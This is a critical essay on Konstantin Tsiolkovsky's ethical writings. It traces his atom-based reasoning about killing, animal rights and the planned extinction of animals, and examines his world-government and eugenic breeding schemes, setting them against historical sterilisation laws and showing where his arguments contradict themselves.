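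In the *Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky also suggests that the pleasant and unpleasant feelings in every mortal life cancel out exactly, which would undermine the whole calculation. If he is right, w is zero for people, cows and birds alike, and removing any of them would not change the average. Only replacing them with immortal beings, whose pleasures need not be offset by unpleasant feelings, would raise it, and that would be as good a reason to replace people as to replace cattle. He says he doubts the hypothesis "very strongly", but he still uses it to warn against suicide.

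### Killing

The formula does not distinguish preventing a birth from ending a life. If a man whose remaining years would be worse than the average dies painlessly in his sleep, the average rises, and it rises sooner than if he were sterilised, because no atom has to spend those years in his brain. By Tsiolkovsky's account, the atoms already there lose nothing either. The next thing they feel is another life, and in the *Ethics* he says outright that death is the passage to a better one. Killing the man would therefore seem to benefit them. The same reasoning applies to happy people, since even the happiest person alive falls far short of the perfect beings to come.

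Tsiolkovsky did not want people to draw this conclusion. "New Ethics" forbids killing anyone, including murderers and enemies in war. It excuses someone who kills a robber in self-defence, as it would excuse an accident, but does not approve of the killing. Tsiolkovsky's reasons are that violent death is agonising, that people will be far more cheerful when they need not fear it, and that courts have executed many innocent and great men. The *Ethics* likewise compares crime to a thunderstorm, which kills few people but frightens a great many.

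These are good reasons for a law against murder, and a selfish atom could accept all of them. But they concern pain, fear and mistakes, so they don't apply to a painless killing that nobody expects or discovers and that removes a life well below the average. More importantly, none of them is that the victim loses something by dying.

Tsiolkovsky had a theory under which painless killing might be impossible. He thought that pleasure comes from vibrations in the brain speeding up and pain from their slowing down, so dying must hurt, and a quick death must hurt more intensely than a slow one. A long old age would then be the best way to undergo the pain that comes with having lived. But he also says that the total amount of pain may be the same either way. If it is, a murderer only compresses suffering that the victim would have gone through anyway. Tsiolkovsky adds that he would be glad to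 be wrong about this.

Tsiolkovsky also considers what would happen if humanity chose to destroy itself. Its atoms would then live in animals, which would be worse for them. If people first destroyed every plant and animal, life would begin again after a million or a decillion years, with lambs again groaning in the teeth of tigers, and for the atoms this would follow at once. Given his premises, this is a reasonable reply to a pessimist who wants to end all life on Earth. But it gives no reason against a single murder, because the remaining people would go on running the planet. It also gives no reason against killing by someone who has better creatures ready to replace the victims.

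Tsiolkovsky does not develop the best objection to killing in the *Ethics*. He compares a brother or a friend to a temple, and the atoms to worshippers who come and go. Whether the temple stands or falls, the worshippers will move to other temples or sleep in the desert. He says that all the worshippers are equally dear to him, but that when he loves a friend, he really loves the building. This seems right, and it explains what is wrong with killing someone painlessly, since it destroys the building. But in his theory only the worshippers matter. To value the building for itself, he would have to give up the claim that removing a life is harmless as long as its atoms go somewhere better.

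### How much the Earth matters to an atom

Both *Scientific Ethics* and *Cosmic Philosophy* put the number of inhabited planets in the known universe at about a million billion (10¹⁵). If atoms mix freely among these planets, an atom can expect to spend only about one second of every 32 million years of felt life on Earth. Even if people turned the Earth from a hell into a paradise, only that one second would be better for the atom.

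The rest of the universe has little room for improvement either. *Scientific Ethics* says that perfect beings have left perhaps a "billionth" of the planets to develop on their own, and Tsiolkovsky uses "billion" to mean 10¹². That would be about a thousand planets like the Earth. Ending the suffering on all of them would improve an atom's prospects by about one part in 10¹², so a purely selfish atom has almost no reason to care about suffering anywhere.

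Because the Earth will not last forever, an atom can spend only a finite time on it, even if the atom's life is endless. A finite period has no effect on an average taken over all eternity. To make the Earth matter, Tsiolkovsky has to give more weight to the atom's next few lives than to the rest.

In the *Ethics* he comes close to doing this. He notices that if life in the cosmos is generally perfect, death on Earth might bring bliss in the heavens, but he replies that gravity will keep our atoms here for a very long time. Even hydrogen molecules, the fastest, move at about two kilometres a second, and a body needs about eleven to leave the Earth. The true atom cannot escape on its own either, because it sits inside a chemical atom that hardly ever breaks up. He concludes that its next lives will be on Earth, so we have to look after the Earth whether we like it or not.

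This reply is good but limited. It means that the values in the table, not those of a universe full of perfect beings, describe the next lives an atom will be part of. But those lives are far off. Tsiolkovsky calculated that an atom returns to a human brain only after about a billion years, and to the brains of livestock after about 100 million, with a similar figure for other vertebrates. Together, these figures imply that an atom takes nearly 50 million years to enter any vertebrate brain. He also expected animals to be gone from the Earth in 100,000 years. He concludes that we can ignore animals, apart from a "small fear" of becoming one, which he hopes will do people good.

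But this removes most of the selfish reason for getting rid of animals. If an atom has about 50 million years to wait, it makes no difference to the atom whether people reform the Earth this century or in a million years. The atom also has no reason to want this done "as quickly as possible", as Tsiolkovsky asks in "Citizens of the Universe".

He suspected, correctly, that his estimate was too long, because dead bodies and plant remains return to living things much faster than rock or air does. The carbon that a person breathes out today may be in a blade of grass this summer and in a cow soon afterwards. If a person's atoms move that quickly, many of them will be in animals well before anyone has perfected the Earth, so a selfish person has a reason to hurry after all. This is the strongest form of his case, but he never redid the calculation, and he still said that the atoms of people now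 alive would return to life too late to become part of any imperfect creature.

### The same reward for everyone

In the *Ethics*, Tsiolkovsky asks why any particular person should make an effort. If everyone else does good and I alone do evil, the harm to my own future is tiny compared with the good that others do for me, so it seems that I need not be too careful about how I behave. He replies that bad examples multiply like bacteria, that one person's mistake may have enormous effects, and that wrongdoers suffer from guilt, make others afraid and risk losing their freedom.

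Some of this is true, but it mostly concerns this life and wrongs that other people find out about. A few pages later he imagines a slightly dishonest act that would make him happy and that nobody could discover. He says it would make his endless future worse, but by so little that he could ignore it, and that a person with a pure soul would still not do it. He concludes that one should not rely too much on the results of reason or neglect higher ideals. This is a large concession, because it means an argument from self-interest cannot rule out a small, secret wrong.

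The argument has a structural problem because every atom has the same prospects, no matter what the person it once belonged to did. If I work all my life to improve the world, all atoms benefit equally, including those of people who did nothing or made things worse.

Tsiolkovsky was still worrying about this in May 1935, a few months before he died. In a section of *Cosmic Philosophy* on his doubts, he observed that some crimes go unpunished in life. It would be useful, he thought, if people could be certain of punishment after death, but science, as he understood it, gave no grounds for that certainty. He found it unpleasant that, by his own theory, those responsible for imperialist wars receive the same happy and perfect life after death as Galileo, Copernicus and Giordano Bruno. He considered whether the idea of reward and punishment might be true because it was so useful, but admitted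 that it was not scientific. He suggested instead that gratitude to nature for the bliss to come might keep people from evil as effectively as fear does.

Perhaps it would, but gratitude is not self-interest as he had defined it. A grateful person behaves well even though she would get the same reward for behaving badly. In effect, he was returning to the *Ethics*, where love for the First Cause had to do what self-interest could not.

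Self-interest does give each atom a reason to want everyone else to behave well, and so to support rules that bind everybody. This fits the opening of "New Ethics", which relies on the atom's chances more explicitly than the other essays. It begins by demanding that humanity find its wisest member, put him in charge of all people, and obey him, rather than by appealing to individual conscience.

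## The rights of animals and their planned extinction

Tsiolkovsky again relied on superior people when he set out the rights of animals in "The Rights of Matter and Lower Beings and the Duties of the Higher", a short archive essay from March 1934. He begins by saying that even the perfect beings who govern the universe eventually turn into stone, plants and animals, and that in each form they want either a happy life or the peaceful sleep of non-being. Stones cannot act, and plants and lower beings cannot reason, so none of them has duties. But he says they all have rights, which conscious beings must secure for them.

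### Four lists of rights

The essay gives each kind of matter its own list.

| Holder | Rights during its present life | What its matter may become next |
|---|---|---|
| Inorganic matter | None listed | Plants and the lowest animals; higher, happy beings |
| Plants and the lowest animals | None listed | Inorganic matter; plants and similar organisms; higher beings |
| Animals | To be free from torment and violent death | Inorganic matter; lower, almost plant-like beings; perfect beings |
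| Imperfect people | To eat, live and die naturally; to have the help of the strong and as happy a life as possible | Inorganic matter or lower organic matter; the perfect human form |

Only the middle column lists protections for a creature while it lives. The last column concerns the matter in its body, and every row has the same rule in effect, that matter may be inorganic, plant-like or perfect but must never again become an animal or an imperfect person.

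The rights of a stone make more sense if they belong to its atoms rather than to the stone itself, which nobody can wrong. If atoms are what really feels, breeding a miserable creature that absorbs one of them makes that atom's future worse. In "A Summary of Cosmic Philosophy" (August 1933), Tsiolkovsky describes a right of matter not to take on an imperfect and tormented form. He adds that we are matter too, so we share this right. Most of what he calls the rights of animals is therefore the right of matter not to become part of an animal again.

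In Tsiolkovsky's ethics, only the most perfect people, or their still more perfect descendants, can put these rights into effect. They also stand to gain from doing so, since their own atoms will one day be in soil or grass. There is nothing wrong with acting for those who cannot speak for themselves, as guardians do for infants, but a court can examine whether a guardian is serving the child or himself, and Tsiolkovsky gives nobody the power to examine the most perfect people in this way.

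### Imperfect people

The essay lists cripples, idiots, the weak and the violent as examples of imperfect people. They may marry anyone who will have them, but they may not have children, and Tsiolkovsky expects them to die out soon. He asks whether this ban is a torment and therefore violates their rights. "Not at all!" he answers, because they can satisfy their parental instinct by looking after and teaching other people's children.

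That might console some of them. But he is deciding for them how much childlessness hurts, and many people who want children would say it hurts a great deal. If they are right, the ban violates the right to be free from torment that he grants to all matter.

Tsiolkovsky would also take away as much of violent people's freedom as it takes to make them harmless, but he wants them otherwise to live as happily as they can, even if their work does not pay for their keep. He argues that having children would harm them, because they might then be reborn as violent people. This risk is negligible by his own estimate of how long an atom takes to return to a human brain, even if violence is inherited. Seven months earlier, in the "Summary", he had wanted talented offenders to have children, but he makes no such exception here.

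### Which animals may live

Tsiolkovsky lets people use plants and the lowest animals as they please. When such an organism dies, its matter goes into non-being, which is allowed under the list for such organisms. He says its matter gains a higher form if a higher human eats it.

This fits poorly with the *Theorems of Life*, where Tsiolkovsky says nobody can doubt that plants and even single-celled organisms feel, and that the lowest animals express pain and joy by moving. He still answers that such lives are close to non-being.

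That might be true of a cabbage, but it is a risky assumption about insects because there are so many of them. If an insect suffered only a ten-thousandth as much as a dog, poisoning ten million insects would cause as much suffering as poisoning a thousand dogs. He also does not say which animals count as the lowest, only that mammals and "some" vertebrates feel noticeable pain.

Animals of middle rank can suffer, and they torment one another even when people leave them alone. Tsiolkovsky thinks their existence is undesirable both for this reason and because they are not conscious of existing in the way people are. In his view, people should not hurt these animals but should do everything possible to stop them breeding, until none are left on Earth.

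Tsiolkovsky makes an exception for harmful animals, such as predators, poisonous species and pests that eat crops. He admits that exterminating them without cruelty is hard, because people today lack the strength and means to do it without causing suffering.

### A right that killing does not break

Tsiolkovsky nevertheless says that killing harmful animals will not violate their rights, because death will take them into non-being, a lower life or a higher one. The table does allow these outcomes for their matter, but it also forbids torment and violent death, and he has just admitted that the animals will suffer both. He considers the rights of their matter and ignores those of the animals themselves.

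Tsiolkovsky could instead have said that animals have a right not to die violently, but that it can sometimes be outweighed. A wolf's right might count for less than the same right of all the deer it would otherwise kill. This would be a reasonable position, and it would oblige people to kill as few wolves as possible and to stop once they had a gentler method. If killing a wolf violates no right, the wolf's rights give people no reason to limit the killing.

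Tsiolkovsky's reasoning would also justify far more killing than he intends. Any animal's death leads to the same outcomes, so if they justify shooting a wolf, they also justify slaughtering a harmless cow. They would justify killing imperfect people too, since their matter may go to the same places. Tsiolkovsky applies the point to violent people but draws the opposite conclusion. He says that letting them live out their lives respects their rights, because they will pass into one of these forms when they die. If the same fact supports killing the wolf and sparing the violent person, it cannot explain why he treats them differently.

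Besides, death does not reliably produce the outcomes Tsiolkovsky describes. Crows and foxes may eat a dead wolf within a day, and some of its matter then becomes part of an animal again, which the wolf's list excludes. He could promise the outcomes in the table only once all the other animals of middle rank were gone.

It is unclear what the right against violent death still protects. In "Earthly Ethics", written a month earlier, Tsiolkovsky defines death as a simplification of the way matter is combined. Illness and old age simplify a body slowly, and death does so very quickly, but nothing is destroyed. Since an atom cannot die, the right would have to belong to the whole animal, which he regards as a society of atoms rather than a single being with something to lose.

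Tsiolkovsky also cannot base an animal's right against violent death on the fear of death, which was one of his main reasons against murdering people. In the same dialogue he says that animals never think about death, and he calls such thoughts a sad though mistaken privilege of human beings. A hunted deer can be terrified without having any idea of death, but terror and pain already count as torment, so a separate right against violent death adds nothing. Even the right against torment lapses when people have no painless method, as in the case of the predators.

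Belief in rebirth need not lead to this conclusion. The English reformer Henry Salt, in *Animals' Rights Considered in Relation to Social Progress*, pointed out that Buddhist and Pythagorean teaching combined a belief in reincarnation with a rule against killing or injuring harmless animals. In most versions of that belief, an animal has lived before, perhaps as a relative of the person who kills it, and the killer may suffer for the act in a later life. Tsiolkovsky's atoms have no memories, and the killer's atoms have the same prospects as everyone else's. His version of rebirth therefore makes death harmless to the victim and gives the killer no reason for restraint.

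### Whether preventing births is enough

Preventing animals from breeding avoids the contradiction about killing, and for tame animals it might work well. Farmers already decide which of their animals breed, and neutered cats and dogs often seem content. Tsiolkovsky asks whether people suffer from having no children but never asks the same about animals, though many species may suffer little.

Tsiolkovsky has no method for wild animals. In "Citizens of the Universe" he calls stopping the imperfect from reproducing "very easy" and says there are many ways to do it, but he names none in that passage.

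Preventing births also does nothing about the suffering of animals already alive. If people sterilised every wolf and deer in a forest, the wolves would go on killing deer for the rest of their lives, and would starve if the deer ran out first. If people sterilised only the wolves, the deer would multiply until hunger killed many of them. To give every animal in the forest a natural death, people would have to separate the wolves from the deer and feed the wolves something else. Later writers on wild-animal suffering have faced the same problem.

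His lists also conflict over animals that nobody kills. Tsiolkovsky thinks that the rights of plants need no protection because plants can produce only plants. He overlooks grazing, which turns grass into part of a cow every day, although the grass has a right not to become an animal. In *The Living Universe*, dated 1923 rather than 1918 in its online edition, he estimates that a body replaces its matter 240 times in 60 years. At that rate, a cow that lives for 20 years uses up the matter of 80 cows. Killing her painlessly at once would spare most of that matter from becoming an animal, so the rights of the grass favour killing her over sterilising her and letting her die naturally.

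### The animals and plants that would remain

The 1934 essay does not discuss farm animals. Tsiolkovsky comes closest in *The Living Universe*, where he describes the future Earth as if looking back on it. In this future, even supposedly useful animals have had to disappear, and the slaughter of higher animals has ended. People no longer use any animal that noticeably suffers or rejoices, and keep only a few lower ones that feel slightly more than plants do.

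Tsiolkovsky makes one exception, for the various animals that large scientific institutions still keep. He describes their life as an eternal Maslenitsa, the Russian week of feasting before Lent. Their keepers do not kill or hurt them, or let them hurt one another. But if these animals breed, matter will continue to be born in a form that the later lists forbid, and if they do not breed, the institutions will soon have no animals left.

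More importantly, the institutions show that Tsiolkovsky could imagine higher animals living happily in human care. Suffering alone does not justify getting rid of them, since people could look after them instead. To justify it, he would have to argue that caring for so many animals takes too much land and labour, or that even a happy animal should not exist because it lacks reason. He seems to have believed both, but neither reason is about sparing animals pain.

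In *The Future of the Earth and Humanity*, a booklet he published in 1928, Tsiolkovsky proposes killing wild animals rather than letting them grow old without young. A volunteer labour army of ten million would clear the tropics on a front 1,000 kilometres long and 10 metres deep. The workers would shelter in movable cages of fine metal netting, destroy all plant and animal life in the strip ahead, roll the cages forward, and plant crops inside. He expects them to clear enough land each day to feed at least 100,000 people.

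In Tsiolkovsky's plan, the sea animals come later, when the population reaches 400 billion and people begin to cover the oceans with rafts that carry soil, crops and houses. The rafts block the sunlight, so the animals below must disappear or dwindle to a minimum. Tsiolkovsky calls this a "great moral satisfaction" because it will end the suffering that predators cause in the water.

Covering the oceans would cause a great deal of suffering before the animals died out. The algae would die for lack of light, then the animals that eat them would starve, followed by the predators. Doing it gradually, as Tsiolkovsky proposes, would not prevent this, because fish would go on spawning and more of their young would go hungry. He cannot easily reply that fish hardly feel, because a few pages later he remarks that the small amount of oxygen in seawater does not stop sea animals from frolicking and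 thinking in their own way.

Tsiolkovsky also expects the rafts to quadruple the room for people, give them control over the clouds, and leave more carbon dioxide for crops because sea animals will no longer absorb it. He wanted a world without animals long before he designed any rafts, so it would be unfair to treat the moral argument as an excuse for taking over the sea. But because the rafts also benefit people, they are a weak test of his principles. His willingness to give up farm animals is a better test because they are useful, although by then his people have plenty of fruit to eat.

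Under Tsiolkovsky's plan, most wild plants would disappear too. In *The Plant of the Future*, a 1929 booklet, he judges plants by the share of sunlight's energy they turn into food. By his figures, a field of wheat stores about 0.016 per cent in the grain, and bananas store 1.6 per cent in the fruit. He puts a spineless cactus bred by the American Luther Burbank at between 14 and 29 per cent, though he had to guess how much energy it contains. The ideal plant would have as little trunk, branch and leaf as possible, and its fruit would contain chlorophyll and do the work of leaves. He calls the timber of wild forests "dead capital" and wants the forests cleared.

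These plants would grow under transparent covers with organisms that help them, such as soil bacteria. Tsiolkovsky would eliminate everything that harms the crop. He lists microbes, fungi, insects, birds and other animals as pests, and calls them "cruel enemies" without mentioning what they might feel.

Such farming is conceivable. Cultivated bananas fruit without pollination, and growers have pollinated date palms by hand for thousands of years. The greater danger is that a world living on a few highly selected crops could lose one of them to disease. Separate covers would slow an outbreak, but some diseases would still spread between them.

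Tsiolkovsky describes the smallest complete version of this world in "The Dominion of Life and Reason" (1932). A sealed quartz sphere floating in space contains fruit plants, soil, water, air, bacteria and a family of four to six rational beings. The plants weigh about 100 kilograms, as does the family, and the soil, water, air and bacteria together weigh another 100. The family eats the fruit, and its waste feeds the plants. Each bit of matter therefore spends, on average, one year in three in a rational being. Tsiolkovsky uses the sphere to show that matter can live almost without interruption, but it also fits the rights he drew up two years later, because matter passes from soil to plants to rational beings and back to soil without ever becoming part of an animal.

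In the sphere, those rights are respected only if the family is perfect. Tsiolkovsky thinks a plant gains a higher form when a higher human eats it. He must then also accept that it takes on a form the list forbids when an imperfect person eats it, yet the first right he gives imperfect people is the right to eat.

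## Selective breeding and the fate of imperfect people

Tsiolkovsky's 1934 list of rights forbids imperfect people to have children, but it does not explain who decides which people are imperfect. He had dealt with that question in his plans for a world government, the earliest published of which was *Grief and Genius* (1916). Hagemeister's *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel* cites that booklet and "The Ideal Order of Life" (1917) for a detailed account of how society would select its fittest members.

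In 1928 Tsiolkovsky worked out the numbers in another booklet, *The Social Organisation of Humanity*, where he says *Grief and Genius* already contains the essence of the scheme. He wrote more openly about marriage and births in "What to Do on Earth?", a typescript also dated to 1928 in its online edition.

### Elections from the village to the world

Everyone who wants to take part joins a village of 113 people. The men elect the six men they think most intelligent, knowledgeable and conscientious, and the women elect six women. Half of these twelve stay to govern the village. The other half go to live with people elected by nearby villages, in a community of 226, and after a while the two halves change places. The community of 226 elects its best members in the same way, and so on through six levels. The top level is a single community of 678, whose council governs the Earth.

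| Level | Communities on Earth | Members of each | Council of each | People under each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Supreme | 1 | 678 | 36 | 1.6 billion |
| 5. Region | 23 | 565 | 30 | 71.2 million |
| 4. Province | 521 | 452 | 24 | 3.0 million |
| 3. District | 13,290 | 339 | 18 | 120,400 |
| 2. Township | 375,900 | 226 | 12 | 4,260 |
| 1. Village | 14.1 million | 113 | 6 | 113 |

The odd figure of 113 comes from a calculation. Let N be the number of people in the whole system, a the number in each village, and f the fraction that every community sends up to the next level. Tsiolkovsky assumes that a community at level k is k times as large as a village. Then N · fᵏ⁻¹ people reach level k, and at the top level, n, they must fill exactly one community:

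N · fⁿ⁻¹ = n · a

With 1.6 billion people, six levels, and six people going up from each village (so that f = 6/a), a is 113 and f is about 5.3 per cent. Tsiolkovsky admits that his assumptions have little basis and that only experience could supply the right numbers. He knew that the world's population had reached 1.9 billion, but left out 300 million to allow for the independent smallholders, offenders and some of the sick who would be outside the communities.

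Tsiolkovsky wanted a larger population partly because it would allow more rounds of elections and therefore, he thought, better rulers. By his own equation this would help very little, since a thousandfold increase in population would raise the number of levels only from six to about eight.

Tsiolkovsky prefers indirect elections because nobody can judge millions of strangers. He also thinks ordinary people cannot recognise a genius, though they can recognise someone a little better than themselves. Men and women vote separately because otherwise, he says, they would choose one another for their looks. To prevent corruption, elected people spend half their time governing those who elected them, and only these electors can expel them, not their fellow members at the higher level. This is a real safeguard, but "New Ethics" has nothing similar for the wisest man, whom all humanity must obey.

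However, Tsiolkovsky (1934), in *Evaluation of people*, ranks outstanding people in a way that casts doubt on his elections. He puts first those whom a few love, many hate and the powerful kill in their youth, and gives Giordano Bruno as his example. Forgotten geniuses such as Mendel come third, and people who win success, honour and wealth early come sixth. If this ranking is right, voters will tend to promote people of the sixth rank and overlook those of the first.

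Such voters might still choose competent administrators. But Tsiolkovsky also wants the elections to identify the best parents for the next generation, and the problem is worse there. In his ranking, the greatest people usually leave no children. That could be a reason to help them have some, but their contemporaries fail to recognise them, so the help would come centuries too late.

### Who may marry and who may have children

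Life changes with each level of the hierarchy. Villagers use gold as money and treat animals as people do today. At the second level, people take only milk and labour from animals, and at the top they have neither money nor animals.

Higher rank also brings less freedom to marry. Villagers have the widest choice, while a member of the supreme community may marry only someone from the top two levels. Anyone who objects can move down to a community with looser rules. Tsiolkovsky intends these rules to keep the best family lines together.

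Tsiolkovsky wants the higher communities to use every scientific means to have more children, and the lower ones to have fewer. This rule would have little effect at first, because he thought the Earth was almost empty, but it would become stricter as the planet filled up. Since a village elects only 12 of its 113 members, nearly nine people in ten would belong to the village level alone. The restriction would therefore eventually apply to ordinary, healthy people whose neighbours had elected others instead.

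Tsiolkovsky offers several formulas for a person's worth. In one of them he multiplies four things:

worth = health × amount of knowledge × quality of knowledge × agreement between thought and action

Tsiolkovsky multiplies a person's scores rather than adding them, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. He says that someone with a mind as weak as a sheep's is of little use, however healthy and merciful. In another version, he gives his own *Monism* as the measure of true understanding. A healthy and learned man who thought Tsiolkovsky's philosophy mistaken would therefore score low and perhaps have fewer children.

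Under Tsiolkovsky's scheme, nobody may have a child without the community's permission. He calls an unauthorised birth an act of violence, because unhappy children ask their parents why they were brought into the world to suffer. He had already considered the question in "The Ideal Order of Life", which has a chapter on the rights of beings not yet born.

The definition of violence matters because the first law of Tsiolkovsky's society forbids force except against those who use it themselves. People who dislike the communities may live alone on their own land, where that is the only law. If an unauthorised birth counts as violence, even they need permission to have children. The penalty for violence is confinement and the loss of the right to have children. Tsiolkovsky does not say that a couple with an unauthorised baby would go to a penal colony, but his laws imply it.

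A couple who has a child without the community's approval does not seem to have attacked anyone. Before the birth there was no child to force, and most people, including most disabled people, do not regret being alive. If a child's life were certain to be nothing but torment, one could reasonably say that the parents had wronged it. But Tsiolkovsky's rule covers every unapproved birth, even if the child would be happy.

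### Selected fathers

Tsiolkovsky would begin by encouraging ordinary marriages for love, supporting parents and rewarding mothers of large families. He would then try to improve the human breed by experiment. If the bride and groom consented, a specially chosen man would father the bride's child. She would live with her husband until the child was born and it was time to conceive another with a chosen father. One such man could have children with thousands of women.

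Tsiolkovsky calls this the "right of the first night", but without the despotism, since anyone may refuse. He asks whether a husband who is a poor specimen could be dissatisfied with delightful children. He expects that some could, since he then recommends artificial insemination, which would spare husbands jealousy and humiliation and waste less of the fathers' "precious material". Later in the same typescript, he declines to discuss the fastest ways of improving the breed because readers are not ready for them, although he has already described one. The booklet he published that year does not mention the chosen fathers.

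Modern breeders estimate the gain from such a scheme with a simple equation:

children's advantage = h² × (father's advantage + mother's advantage) / 2

Here h² is the heritability of a trait, roughly the share of the differences between people that parents pass on through their genes. For example, the tallest twentieth of men are on average about 14 centimetres taller than other men. If they fathered every child, the mothers were of average height, and heritability was 0.8, the children would be between 5 and 6 centimetres taller than usual. Tsiolkovsky was right that the next generation would start with better mothers and gain further.

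Tsiolkovsky's villagers elect people for their wisdom and mercy, but nobody knows how heritable these traits are, and a vote measures them only roughly. The higher communities also have better homes, schools and company, so their children would probably do better than village children even if heredity played no part. The councils would take this as proof that the breeding was working.

Inbreeding would also be a practical problem. A township of 4,260 people has only about a thousand adult women, so a single father could produce nearly all of its next generation. His children would be half-siblings, so the township would need very accurate records and fathers from elsewhere for the following generation.

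Tsiolkovsky says that people should abandon any moral or legal rule that harms the higher aims, because "everything is permitted to us, but not everything is useful". He adds that someone said this long ago, presumably meaning St Paul, who used almost the same words to the Corinthians to argue for sexual restraint.

Besides intelligence and beauty, Tsiolkovsky wanted to breed people who would live longer and be less capable of suffering. But pain helps people avoid injury, and those born unable to feel it often hurt themselves badly without noticing.

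### Care without children

"What to Do on Earth?" argues that imperfect people should be allowed to die out because everyone must understand that life should aim at perfection and the end of suffering, and those who cannot understand this should not exist. But Tsiolkovsky forbids killing them, and he counts starving or humiliating a person to death as killing. He says that other people must care for them as they care for themselves.

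As in the list of rights, imperfect people may marry and may adopt or teach other people's children. Tsiolkovsky calls their childlessness a special and undeserved favour because it spares women the pain of labour and their husbands the distress of watching it.

He is unusually specific here about the method, which is to sterilise the wives. He says castration is easy but disfigures strong young men, while women bear the consequences of such an operation lightly. He overlooked vasectomy, which leaves a man's testicles in place and which doctors in Indiana had been performing since 1899. Sterilising a woman meant opening her abdomen and was considerably more dangerous. He requires the couple's consent before a chosen father makes the woman pregnant, but doesn't mention consent for sterilisation.

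Tsiolkovsky is otherwise more generous to disabled people than one might expect. People who are blind, deaf or disabled in other ways make their own special laws, which gives them a say in their own affairs that few governments of the time offered. They probably could not repeal the ban on unauthorised births, though, because it follows from the basic law against violence.

Tsiolkovsky, a schoolteacher, was almost completely deaf and had several children. Under his scheme, a council would have had to decide whether he could have them. A sensible council would have let him, since his deafness was caused by an illness and could not be inherited. But he gives the councils no rule for distinguishing inherited disabilities from acquired ones, and the "cripples" on his 1934 list would include people who had lost a leg in an accident.

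### Confinement without revenge

Tsiolkovsky takes a similar view of criminals. In *The Social Organisation of Humanity* he says that society should regard them as children or sick people, that humanity is to blame for their existence, and that they should be as happy as possible. They may marry, but society limits how many children they have according to their qualities, and carefully preserves the family lines of those with genius.

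"What to Do on Earth?" is stricter about murderers, whose family lines must end, but again makes an exception for useful ones, who lose only their freedom. It therefore lets a gifted murderer have children but forbids a harmless man of low intelligence from doing so. If violence is hereditary, this is the reverse of what would prevent suffering, unless Tsiolkovsky expects the murderer's talent to prevent more suffering than the violence causes. Otherwise, the rule makes sense only if he also values talent for its own sake.

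In Tsiolkovsky's scheme, dangerous people live in separate colonies, with murderers in one, brawlers in another and liars in a third. Unlike disabled people, they do not make their own laws. Putting murderers together might protect everyone else, but it would put each murderer at risk from the others, despite Tsiolkovsky's promise that nobody would be killed.

Tsiolkovsky gives the clearest account of the principle in a short 1935 essay, "Non-resistance or Struggle". He argues that society should limit a violent person's freedom only as far as it must to make him harmless. One man needs a reprimand and training, another a secluded piece of land, a third an isolated island, and a fourth has to live apart from everyone else. As far as circumstances allow, society should not beat, humiliate or harm any of them out of revenge. He points out that we or our relatives might become violent too.

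This is humane by the standards of most prisons, then or now, but it has a disadvantage that Tsiolkovsky does not mention. Punishment has to fit the crime, so a judge can say that two years is enough for a theft. That limit disappears when people are confined for being dangerous, and a petty liar can be held for life if he goes on lying. Tsiolkovsky sets no maximum term and describes no regular review.

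In the English version of the essay, a further aim is the "redemption of offspring of nonsocial people". The Russian word was probably *pogashenie*, which can mean paying off a debt or extinguishing something. Extinguishing fits Tsiolkovsky's other essays much better, so the sentence very likely means that antisocial people should have no descendants.

He then applies the same reasoning to social classes, arguing that a class that exploits others is more dangerous than a single violent man and that the oppressed majority must judge it in the same way. When he wrote this, the Soviet government had recently deported about 1.8 million peasants to remote settlements as class enemies. Tsiolkovsky does not mention the deportations, so one cannot say he was defending them. But his theory would have made them easy to defend, because it allows society to isolate people for being dangerous and to treat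 a whole class as one dangerous person.

### Eugenics in the Soviet Union and abroad

Eugenics was a respectable subject in the Soviet Union of the 1920s. The biologist Nikolai Koltsov founded the Russian Eugenics Society in Moscow in 1920, and the geneticist Yuri Filipchenko opened a eugenics bureau in Petrograd a year later. They and their colleagues mainly gave lectures, sent out questionnaires and traced the pedigrees of talented families. In 1923 the anthropologist Mikhail Volotskoi argued for sterilisation on the American model, but most Russian eugenicists opposed him, and the Soviet state never passed a sterilisation law. By the time the society closed in 1930, Party ideologists were attacking eugenics as a bourgeois science.

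Tsiolkovsky's idea of chosen fathers was less eccentric in this setting than it seems now. In 1929 the geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovsky proposed that Soviet women volunteer for insemination with the sperm of outstanding men. He thought one man could have a thousand children, or even ten thousand. Neither man is likely to have taken the idea from the other, since Tsiolkovsky's version apparently went unpublished. Both could have got it from animal breeding, because Ilya Ivanov had developed artificial insemination of horses in Russia around 1900.

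The parallels to Tsiolkovsky's ban on imperfect people having children are found outside Russia. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907. It covered "confirmed criminals, idiots, imbeciles and rapists", categories close to his own list of imperfect people. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia, and several other countries soon passed sterilisation laws too. Most of the sterilisations took place after Tsiolkovsky wrote his plan.

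| Place | First law | People sterilised |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 (Indiana) | More than 60,000, under the laws of over 30 states |
| Alberta, Canada | 1928 | About 2,800 by 1972 |
| Germany | 1933 | About 400,000 by 1945 |
| Sweden | 1934 | About 63,000 by 1975, many with at least formal consent |

Tsiolkovsky's plan was milder than these laws in some respects. Many American states forbade people they called feeble-minded to marry, whereas his plan would have let everyone marry. He wanted no punishment and wanted imperfect people to live comfortably at public expense, while many American eugenicists complained about the cost of keeping them. The German government, which was already sterilising disabled people, began murdering them in 1939. Tsiolkovsky explicitly ruled out such killing.

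Tsiolkovsky went much further than the American and German laws by requiring permission for every birth on Earth. The American laws applied mainly to people in prisons and asylums, and even the German law listed particular conditions and had a special court decide each case. Tsiolkovsky names no conditions, standard of proof or special court where someone could challenge a refusal. Disputed trials move up to a higher community, but he does not say whether this also applies to permission to have a child.

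Tsiolkovsky also differed from most eugenicists, who hoped to protect or improve a nation or a race. His communities include every people, and he expects them to mix freely until the differences between them shrink. His plan therefore lacks the racism of much Western eugenics. But his government would cover the whole planet, so a couple it threatened could not escape by leaving, as a couple in Alberta or Virginia could.

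### How historians read the plan

Hagemeister describes Tsiolkovsky's plan as the controlled selection and artificial reproduction of the fittest and "the liquidation of all inferior beings", and considers its consequences monstrous. He also connects Tsiolkovsky's comparison of reason to a gardener pulling up weeds with the language of totalitarian utopias. Siddiqi mentions an "unsavory eugenicist worldview", but treats it less as a personal failing than as part of a wider modern ambition to master nature, which the mystics and the Bolsheviks shared.

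Eugenics is central to Tsiolkovsky's ethics. In "What to Do on Earth?" he names his three main aims as filling the Earth with people, artificial selection, and mercy. "Liquidation" is a misleading word for his treatment of people, because in a book on twentieth-century Russia it suggests shooting, and he wanted imperfect people to live out their lives in comfort. The word better suits his treatment of the lower animals, since he would destroy the harmful ones "without any ceremony".

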